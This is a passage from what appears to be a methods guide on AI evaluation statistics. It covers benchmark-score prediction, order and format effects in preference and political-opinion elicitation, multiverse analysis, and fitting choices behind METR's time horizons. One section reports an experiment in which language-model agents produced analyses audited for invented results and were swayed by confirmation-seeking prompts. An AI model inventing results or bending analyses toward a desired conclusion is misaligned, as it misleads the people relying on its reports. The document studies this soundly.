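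Sampling theory predicts that direction, so the sizes are more informative. However, the subsets overlapped heavily, and subsets that share most of their questions also share most of their error, which can make their scores look more reliable than they are. Another model scored 91.8% on a full test and averaged 94.1% on the five small subsets, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Independent random samples of 250 questions would have varied by about 1.6 points. An evaluator who saw only the five subsets might conclude that 94% was accurate to within a point.

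### Predicting benchmarks that nobody ran

Skipping whole benchmarks would save more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They predict a missing score from an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark, and a correction based on two numbers per model and two per benchmark. Before fitting, they stretch percentage scores near 0% and 100% with a logit transform and put all benchmarks on a common scale. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points.

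These predictions estimate the scores that the published table would contain. They don't estimate what a controlled test would give, because many of the table's scores come from developers, who use different prompts and settings.

For a more realistic trial, they took 27 models and predicted each one's scores using only models released earlier, plus a few of its own scores. The typical median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Some of this improvement arises because they counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 25 published scores, ten of them known, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 real ones. The method may well improve with more known scores, but these figures overstate the improvement.

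Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested what makes a score predictable. Benchmarks were easier to predict when models' scores on them varied little, when many models had taken them, and when another benchmark correlated strongly with them. Removing other benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference. Models were easier to predict when they had more known scores and a close peer in the table. High-scoring models were easier too, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that prediction failed on stronger models. The difference may be that the table here usually contained other strong models. Predictions for the newest third of models were worse when based only on the oldest third than when based on the middle third.

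They then asked whether an evaluator could tell in advance which predictions to trust. They tried two warning signs, disagreement between several prediction methods and weak support in the table, such as few known scores or no close peer. A risk score combining the two worked better than either alone. Among the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk scores, the median error was 1.83 points.

So disagreement between the methods is useful as part of a warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that a prediction is accurate, because all the methods learn from the same table and may all be wrong in the same direction if a new model breaks its pattern. The predictions that look safest may also include many on benchmarks where most models score about the same, and an evaluator learns little from those. The researchers tested the risk score on hidden entries from the same table, which is an easier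 test than a new and much stronger model would be.

### Models that answered different questions

The methods that Zhang and colleagues compared need source models with results on the same items. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) dropped this requirement in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*. They convert questions and answers into numerical vectors and compare two models' answers, giving more weight to pairs of answers whose questions are similar. They use these comparisons to place every model in an eight-dimensional space. They then predict a new model's score on a task by averaging the scores of the five nearest models with results on that task.

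They tested it on 93 models and 18 tasks, excluding models from the new model's developer. With one question per task, the average error was 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the plain average. The plain average is a weak baseline here, because on a right-or-wrong task the average of one answer is either 0% or 100%. An earlier method, which compares models only on questions they share, had an error of 17.1, although the models shared few questions. With no shared questions, it can do no better than predict the mean score of other models. Much of the gain over the plain average therefore probably comes from knowing how models usually score on each task.

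With eight questions per task, the plain average had overtaken the new method, with an error of 9.2 points compared with 10.9. A blend of the two had an error of 7.3 points. Item response theory was off by about 34 points with either one or eight questions, which Helm and colleagues attribute to the lack of shared items. They created the gaps in the data by removing results uniformly at random. In real collections, developers and evaluators choose which tests to run and publish, so the missing results may differ systematically from the available ones.

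### Choosing items, and when to use the plain average

A random sample is the best starting point, because the evaluator can calculate both the plain average and the AIPW estimate from the same answers. If the benchmark has distinct categories, the evaluator can sample each in proportion to its size. A model tends to get questions that share a passage or scenario all right or all wrong, so the evaluator should count each group as one draw when calculating the interval. Giving two models the same items helps when comparing them, because some of the random variation from choosing items cancels out.

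Choosing items because they separated earlier models is risky, since it tends to exclude the hard items that all of those models failed. A stronger model may differ from them on those items. Targeted selection makes more sense later, when two fitted methods give different predictions and the result on a particular item could show which is wrong.

Regression suits repeated comparisons among similar models, such as versions of one model from the same training run. An evaluator with full results for existing models can test the regression by fitting it to the weaker ones and predicting the strongest one's score. The plain average is safer when the new model may outperform every source model, when it comes from an unfamiliar developer or training method, or when a decision depends on an unbiased score. With 200 test items, there is little reason to use anything but the plain average for a stronger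 model, because AIPW had the same average error to the nearest tenth of a point and also needs the source models' results on the entire benchmark.

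## Varying the wording and the answer format

Unlike an exam question, a question about politics or values has no answer key, so a single reply doesn't show how much depended on the topic and how much on the wording, the order of the options or the replies that the prompt allowed. The way of asking is part of the inference method, and evaluators have to vary it to find out which conclusions don't depend on it.

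### Asking in both orders

A hypothetical model has no preference between outcomes X and Y but picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. An evaluator who always puts X first will see the model choose X 70% of the time. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), X leads by ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85, where 0 would mean no preference. An evaluator who always puts Y first will find the same gap in Y's favour. If each order appears equally often, the model chooses X (70% + 30%) / 2 = 50% of the time.

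Real order effects vary a lot in size. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which language models chose between pairs of texts. The order decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. The direction can also vary within one model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most of the order checks on models other than GPT-5-mini found little effect, but GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in open text, and towards the last option by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. An evaluator therefore can't estimate an order effect in one format and subtract it from results in another.

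Some of the apparent order effect is a bias toward answering "A". *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which 43 models favoured "A" even with the options in random order. Swapping X and Y changes both the position and the label of each, so averaging over the two orders cancels both position bias and label bias. To find out which bias a model has, an evaluator would need to list option B before option A in some prompts.

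### When the two orders disagree

The evaluator still has to decide how to treat pairs where the answer changes with the order. Every sensible treatment rates X and Y equally for the indifferent model, but the treatments give different results for a model with a mild preference. Suppose a model picks X 80% of the time when X comes first and 40% of the time when X comes second. If the evaluator asks once in each order and the replies are independent, the model picks X both times in 32% of cases, picks Y both times in 12%, and changes its answer in 56%.

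| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the two orders | X wins 60% |
| Discard changed answers | X wins 73% |
| Count changed answers as ties | X wins 32%, Y wins 12%, 56% tied |
| Model the order effect | X would win 62% without it |

The last row assumes that the log-odds of choosing X equal the preference gap plus an order effect when X comes first, and the gap minus that effect when X comes second. The observed log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so the gap is 0.49 and the order effect is 0.90. If this assumption is right, averaging slightly understates the preference. Discarding answers that change with the order doubles it to 0.98, because an option then counts only if it is chosen in both orders. Someone who counts those answers as ties could reasonably report that the model usually has no preference.

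Whether to use all the answers or only the consistent ones matters less when comparing groups with similar order effects. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* examines whether models favour their own writing over other models' writing. In the four cases with enough data on order, the average difference was −0.026 using all the answers and −0.025 using only the consistent ones.

If X always comes first, the evaluator learns only the sum of the preference gap and the order effect, and can't separate them. *DIAL* (2026) shows that with more items the two can be separated even if every pair appears in only one order. For example, if A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, the preference gaps cancel around the loop, so the three log-odds add up to three times the order effect. This assumes the same order effect for every pair, which is doubtful across different questions, so asking in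 both orders is safer. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the system under test favoured the second statement by about 3.6 points in one political science study and showed almost no order effect in another.

### From choices to a utility scale

Researchers often want to place hundreds of outcomes on one scale. The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a score u and assumes

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_X − u_Y)))

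If X beats Y 73% of the time and Y beats Z 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about 1. The scores of X and Z must then differ by about 2, so the model predicts that X beats Z 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. As with ability and difficulty in item response theory, only differences between scores have meaning.

The Thurstone model assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins:

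P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Both models assume a single underlying ranking. They allow an AI model's choices to be inconsistent occasionally, but if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X must usually beat Z. A fitting program will return scores even when this is false. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 90% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

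A predicted 50% could therefore mean that the model is indifferent, or that it strongly prefers X under half of the wordings and Y under the rest. Neither formula can represent "no preference" or a refusal, so researchers usually force a choice and treat an even split as indifference.

### Putting a price on lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on 23 models. The researchers asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers usually sampled ten replies per prompt, averaged over both orders of the outcomes and fitted a Thurstone model. More capable models had more consistent preferences, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

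They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with translations into six other languages, changes to spelling and punctuation, different phrasings of the question, different option labels, and long software-engineering logs placed before the question. The resulting utilities correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on one prompt. But every version forced a choice between two options, so the check couldn't measure the effect of forcing a choice.

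Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They also found that averaging over both orders made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. This is weaker evidence, because removing any order habit would improve the fit, whether or not the habit expresses indifference. The car example shows that order matters when the options are close, but an order effect of constant size would produce the same pattern, whether the model had a mild preference or none.

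Their most striking claim concerns lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, then N₁ lives in the first are worth N₂ in the second when N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). For GPT-4o, the reported ratio is roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. This ratio is very sensitive to a. A utility gap of 0.5 between the countries gives a ratio of 1.6 if a = 1, but 12 if a = 0.2. So a large ratio can mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that its choices hardly depend on how many people are saved.

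In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) retested GPT-4o on the 11 countries from this analysis. They compared every pair in both orders, three times each. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added a "No preference" midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score.

Adding one option therefore removed the whole ranking. This doesn't show that the ranking was noise, because GPT-4o might choose the midpoint whenever a preference is weak, or its training might favour egalitarian answers when one is available. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they didn't test the ten-to-one rate. An evaluator could test it by offering five American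 lives against one Japanese life, with a neutral option. The fitted curve predicts that GPT-4o would choose the one Japanese life. If it didn't, the exchange rate would be a poor description of its choices.

The finding that forced choices fit a ranking has held up on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains (countries, religions, animal species and policies). The fits predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and the least accurate of the 28 fits reached 88.9%. However, the held-out choices were new pairs in the same format. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) likewise notes that passing its own test of numerical judgments would cover only the items and prompts in the test.

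Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the utilities predict anything outside the choice format. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome. Work for a high-utility outcome beat work for a low-utility one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Telling the models to make a strong effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work. This is good evidence against treating the utilities as general motives, but the choices could still be meaningful, since a model could rank outcomes consistently and write equally well for all of them.

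### Political and cultural questionnaires

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores respondents from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the test to ten models. Without an instruction to pick an option, four of the ten never gave a valid answer, and the model with the most valid answers gave them for only 76% of the propositions.

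The researchers then forced answers from two of the more compliant models, using ten paraphrases of the question. Depending on the paraphrase, Mistral 7B switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 on 23. Changing the prompt from asking how GPT-3.5 "perceives" the propositions to asking it to "state" its opinion moved its position from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten paraphrases, so the data supported a claim about the quadrant much better than one about the exact position.

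Changing the answer format had a different kind of effect. Röttger and colleagues asked the same models to write short opinion pieces that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed in the other direction on any proposition. This suggests that multiple choice made both models readier to agree, since answers that were simply unstable should have changed in both directions. That could happen even if the models' relative support for the propositions stayed much the same.

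*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models, from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages. It sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other settings. Most of the models leaned left-libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format significantly affected their coordinates.

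They rotated the options so that guessing, or always picking the first option, would average out to (0, 0), but that is also the position of a perfect centrist. Some of the smallest models landed near the centre, and Debevc and colleagues warn against reading this as moderation. A single run can instead make random answers look like a political lean. Under their reconstruction of the test's scoring, random answers give an economic score with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so one result of −2 is weak evidence of a left-wing lean.

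Rotation doesn't cancel a habit of agreeing, because agreeing with these propositions expresses a political position. Negating the propositions can help. Röttger and colleagues describe earlier work in which GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist on a negated version of the test.

Cultural surveys have similar problems. Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, and separately changed whether the model replied with a number or the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model shifts by about that much if it moves one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions.

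In another experiment, Khan and colleagues rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values and had models rate 600 pairs. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions, including indulgence versus restraint. Ratings on power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) changed significantly only with the number of points on the scale. Some of these variations arguably change the question as well as the format. For example, the researchers counted a difference between the career coach and hiring manager roles as instability, though people in those roles could reasonably want different things from a letter.

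### Is there a stable attitude to recover?

Khan and colleagues conclude that expressed preferences are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". On this reading, even a better questionnaire could not measure an underlying attitude, because there isn't one. Debevc and colleagues instead treat each format as a noisy measurement and average over many. Some evidence supports this approach too. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research by Rozado in which models leaned in a consistent political direction across different questionnaires. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models went through role-play scenarios in several stages, and none moved more than 8.5 points overall on a 200-point scale. That shows stability within one kind of exercise, which is weaker evidence than stability across formats would be.

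An average can't settle the disagreement. In an invented example, two models choose X over Y at these rates in four formats:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 65% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Model Q | 95% | 90% | 20% | 40% | 61% |

An evaluator can distinguish between these readings by predicting results in a format left out of the estimate. Averaging any three formats predicts the fourth to within 5 points for model P, but the error for model Q is between 28 and 55 points. With a full questionnaire, the evaluator would estimate the model's tendency on each item from some formats and predict its answers to the same items in another. A fair baseline for comparison uses only the model's overall rate of agreement in the new format. If the item estimates predict the answers better than this baseline, the model has something stable,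 even when every answer shifts towards agreement. Otherwise, there is no evidence of a tendency that carries over between formats.

The effect of changing the prompt will probably differ between topics and models. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that prompting changed some political stances but not others. No technique they tried changed the models' positions on the blockade of Qatar, for instance. On disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Averaging over languages would hide this dependence, which a user may need to know about.

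A model's choices can also be inconsistent when the format stays fixed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks: the funniness of jokes, moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, city populations and isotope half-lives. They used four wordings, both orders and random labels. They tested a rule that should hold if choices come from one ranking plus identically distributed noise. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, each at least half the time, X should beat Z at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. All seven models violated this rule significantly, even within a single wording and order.

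This is strong evidence against the standard Bradley–Terry model, but weaker evidence against the version of Thurstone's model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own σ. If X's utility varies widely while Y's and Z's hardly vary, X might beat Y 63% of the time, Y might beat Z almost always, and X might beat Z only 75% of the time. These rates break the rule even though they fit a single ranking. Cycles are stronger evidence against this version, because no choice of σ can produce one. In one cycle, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

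Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model mixes several consistent rankings, using one of them for each choice. A mixture usually predicted the choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five.

Several models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, where there is a correct answer, so multiple rankings don't necessarily reflect competing value systems. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one, which looks like confusion about Denver. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. The result shows that one average ranking leaves something out, but it doesn't establish what causes the inconsistency.

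Even when a tendency carries over between formats, its average level depends on which formats the evaluator includes. An evaluator can balance the two orders of a pair by using each half the time, but there is no obvious balance between multiple-choice questions and essays. If a model agrees with a proposition in every multiple-choice prompt and disagrees in every essay, the evaluator can get any average by changing the mix. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people are likely to use them and limiting claims to those settings. Someone worried about political slant in essays should have the model write essays, vary the instructions, and report the results separately from any questionnaire score.

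## Fitting several defensible models to the same results

An evaluator can check a conclusion by changing the wording or answer format to get new replies, or by keeping the same replies and changing the analysis. Changing the analysis usually takes less computing because nobody has to run the AI model again. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) described this approach and repeated an analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. Researchers now use the term "multiverse analysis" more broadly, for running every defensible combination of choices, including the assumed form and the fitting rule, and reporting all the results.

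### The procedure

These steps follow Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, with more detail about reporting:

1. List every choice in the analysis that could reasonably have gone another way, such as which attempts to exclude, how to weight the tasks and which curve to fit.
2. Write down the alternatives for each choice and a reason for each alternative, before seeing how any of them affects the result.
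3. Combine the alternatives, and remove combinations that make no sense together.
4. Run all the remaining combinations, or a random sample if there are too many.
5. Report the full spread of results, any combinations that failed to run, and how much each choice moves the result when the others stay fixed.

Linde and colleagues tried this on a study of whether news outlets write more about China in countries that trade more with it. The original analysis found a positive effect of 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.34. They reran it with 144 combinations of six choices, including which keywords mark an article as being about China and how many articles an outlet needs to be included. The central estimate was positive in every combination, but some of the intervals included zero, so confidence that the effect was positive depended on these choices.

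Writing down the reasons for choosing each alternative in advance matters because the choice gives the researcher another way to influence the result. A researcher can make a finding look solid by adding alternatives that hardly change anything, or shaky by adding bad ones. A useful rule is to include an alternative only if the researcher would have been willing to publish it as the only analysis.

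### Counting analyses

If 80% of the analyses support a claim, that doesn't mean the claim is 80% likely to be true. An experiment in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) shows why. Language-model agents received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and chose everything else themselves. Another language model audited each run for invented results and invalid methods. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed, but the runs that passed still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. On a dataset about television news and political views, they even differed on the direction of the effect.

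The agents' instructions also varied, with some prompts describing the hypothesis as implausible and others encouraging the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The audit narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The evidence for each hypothesis was the same throughout, so the share can't have been a measure of how likely the hypothesis was.

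The audit may be biased, because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models that did the analyses. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models'. Sonnet may have done better work, or it may have been lenient towards its own way of working.

Even without biased instructions, all the analyses of a dataset can be wrong. The share that agree also depends on how many variants of each analysis someone chose to include.

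Bertran and colleagues also gave AI agents the written method of one human team that had studied whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the choices the team hadn't written down made little difference. An evaluator could test a report the same way before publishing it.

### The time-horizon formula

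In March 2026, METR published a note on how its widely quoted time horizons depend on modelling choices. The note covers most of these choices but mostly changes them one at a time, so it isn't a full multiverse analysis.

The measurements come from about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. They range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, with none over 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or an estimate if there are no such times. An AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR assumes that

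P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the task's length, and h and β are fitted separately for each AI model. This is the same logistic curve as in the example with four task lengths, written with different letters. When t = h, the exponent is zero and the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. To get the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. Then (t/h)^β = 1/4, and

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

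Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest 50% horizon when the note came out, at h = 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so its fitted success rate falls from 80% to 50% as tasks get about ten times longer. This implies β ≈ 0.6.

The curve has only two parameters, so improving on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. A main author of METR's time-horizon paper pointed this out in an earlier note. He would have preferred a more flexible curve, but thought there were too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

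The fitting rule looks for the h and β that maximise

sum over tasks of w × [S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P)]

where S is the observed success rate on a task and P is the predicted one. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. For the 95% interval, METR repeatedly draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore reflects how much the horizon might change with other tasks of the same kind, but every refit uses a logistic curve.

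### The penalty term

Until 3 March 2026, the fitting rule multiplied the sum above by 10 and then subtracted β², which penalised steep curves. METR now calls the penalty a mistake. It made every curve shallower than the data warranted, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. It also tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

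The old rule doesn't belong in a multiverse analysis as a defensible option, because its penalty pulled β towards zero. If β were zero, a ten-second task and a ten-hour task would be equally hard, which nobody believes about these models. Including the rule would widen the spread of results without adding any real uncertainty. Other penalties on fitted numbers are common and often helpful, as with the ridge regression that predicts benchmark scores.

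### Why failing easy tasks can raise the horizon

To see how much the easy tasks matter, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, and left its other results unchanged. Although the altered results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

This happens because the fitting rule penalizes overconfidence far more near 100% than near 50%. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 attempts at very easy tasks. With all weights equal to 1, a curve that predicts 99.9% scores about 37 points lower on the fitting rule than one that predicts 90%. If the model passes 50 of 100 attempts at hard tasks, a curve that predicts 60% scores only 2 points lower than one that predicts 50%. Both predictions are about 10 percentage points too high, but the first lowers the score 18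 times as much.

Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should have been trivial. A steep curve would have predicted near-certain success on them, so the fitting rule produced a shallow curve that fit worse elsewhere. Without those failures, the fitted curve can be steeper. The published horizons imply that the two curves cross between five and six hours, where both predict about 60% success. The steeper curve is higher for shorter tasks, which raises the 80% horizon, and lower for longer tasks, which reduces the 50% horizon.

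Some of the 12 hours is therefore an artefact. The failures on easy tasks were real, but they aren't evidence that Opus 4.6 can handle longer tasks. A suite with longer tasks would have limited this effect by showing where the model's success rate falls. METR found a substantial drop in the estimated horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the end of the suite.

### Other curves

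METR tried several ways to make the result less sensitive to easy tasks. One version capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, on the grounds that even people occasionally slip on trivial tasks. Another replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly. A third kept the logistic curve but minimised the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates, which treats a 10-point error much the same wherever it occurs. METR also tried local smoothing methods, which don't assume an S-shape, and a version in which all AI models share one value of β and differ only in h.

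For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold across the reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon about 2-fold. Most other models' horizons varied less. For recent models, the alternatives generally lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and often raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. The original method was therefore near one end of the range on both measures, which readers couldn't have told from its confidence interval.

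### Cross-validation

Some methods are better than others, and cross-validation is a standard way to compare them. The evaluator hides part of the data, fits each curve to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the hidden part. A curve that is too flexible fits the noise in the data it was fitted to, so it predicts the hidden part badly.

METR hid one family of tasks at a time, because hiding single tasks would have left similar tasks in the data used to fit the curve and made the test too easy. The common slope predicted best, both by squared error and by the likelihood measure. Local smoothing and most of the other logistic versions did about equally well. A common slope is almost certainly wrong in detail, since different models probably don't all lose reliability at exactly the same rate. But estimating a separate slope from each model's results adds more error through noise than it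 removes.

This affects the headline number, because the common slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and found that predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. So a penalty was reasonable, but it should have pulled the slopes towards their average rather than zero.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated the comparison on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used four measures of prediction error and three ways of weighting the tasks. The common slope gave lower error than separate slopes in 11 of the 12 combinations.

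Nguyen and Fithian then questioned the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve called a spline. METR had tried a separate spline for each model and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single spline to all 26 models, which gave them far more data. Their two versions of the spline model beat the common-slope logistic on all 12 scores. For most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the models' combined results.

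The spline was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI models. A small change in a model's success rate can therefore change a horizon in this range a lot. Suppose a model's success rate falls linearly with the logarithm of task length, from 52% at 2 minutes to 48% at 30 minutes. Its 50% horizon is about 8 minutes. If its success rate improves by 2 percentage points at every task length, its horizon rises to 30 minutes.

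The new method substantially changed the 50% horizons of six models in the 2–15 minute range, and moved some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the spline and the common-slope logistic were nearly identical. This agreement doesn't help in choosing between a common slope and separate slopes, because all the curves compared had a common slope.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into a task length. When they rescaled these abilities to fit the published horizons as closely as possible, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). The published numbers may therefore work better as a general score expressed in minutes than as the literal task length at which success falls to 50%. Either interpretation is enough for comparing which model is stronger, but someone deciding whether to give a model a ten-minute task needs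 the literal length.

Cross-validation tests predictions only on tasks like those in the suite, and very few of those are near or above 12 hours. So two curves can predict the held-out tasks equally well and still cross 50% at quite different task lengths.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks don't help much either. If attempts were independent, the logistic model with a common slope would predict that an AI model's attempts at a given task all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of cases. Once an AI model has passed a task several times, another pass gives little new information about how it performs on tasks of that length.

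### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. An evaluator could reasonably use only the private ones. For most models, excluding the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% in either direction. For Opus 4.6, METR found that it cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had never completed. On three others, the success rate rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%.

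This could be a sign of contamination, or it could reflect the type of task. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other tasks of that type. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Every RE-Bench task is public, so removing the public tasks removes all of RE-Bench, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a task being public from the effect of its type. A few new private optimisation tasks would help separate the two.

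Under either explanation, 12 hours is an unreliable estimate of the model's horizon on software tasks in general. If five of about 230 tasks can account for nearly five hours, the estimate depends heavily on how many tasks of that type the suite happens to include.

### Errors in the task lengths

The logistic fit treats each task's length as exact, but the lengths are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths estimated without a timed attempt are within a factor of 4.

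These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated. When a strong model passes a 5-hour task listed as 15 hours, its estimated horizon goes up. As a crude check, counting every task over 8 hours as 8 hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

A more ambitious check is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the lengths, but anyone can add more of it and see what happens. The steps are:

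1. Estimate how much noise the task lengths already contain.
2. Add extra noise equal to λ times that amount, refit the curve, and repeat this 200 times for each value of λ.
3. Fit the formula new horizon / original horizon = e^(cλ) to the results.
4. Set λ = −1, which corresponds to removing the existing noise, and read off the horizon.

With the standard logistic curve, this gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than before. That implies c ≈ 0.45, so adding the same amount of noise again would raise the horizon to nearly 19 hours on average. But with roughly that much extra noise, the results ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. METR suggests a reduction of about 30% for the strongest models, but can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

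SIMEX assumes the errors are random. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) looked at both random and systematic errors. Including the random uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of horizons across successive models changed by less than 10% in every variation, so these errors matter much more for a single model's horizon than for the trend.

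### Sixteen analyses of one horizon

METR's figures for Opus 4.6 are enough to put together a small multiverse analysis. It combines four curves, two sets of tasks, and the choice of whether to apply SIMEX, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 analyses. The note gives the corrected horizons and their percentage changes, so the uncorrected ones follow by division. Here are the 50% horizons in hours:

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, SIMEX | Private tasks | Private tasks, SIMEX |
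|---|---|---|---|---|
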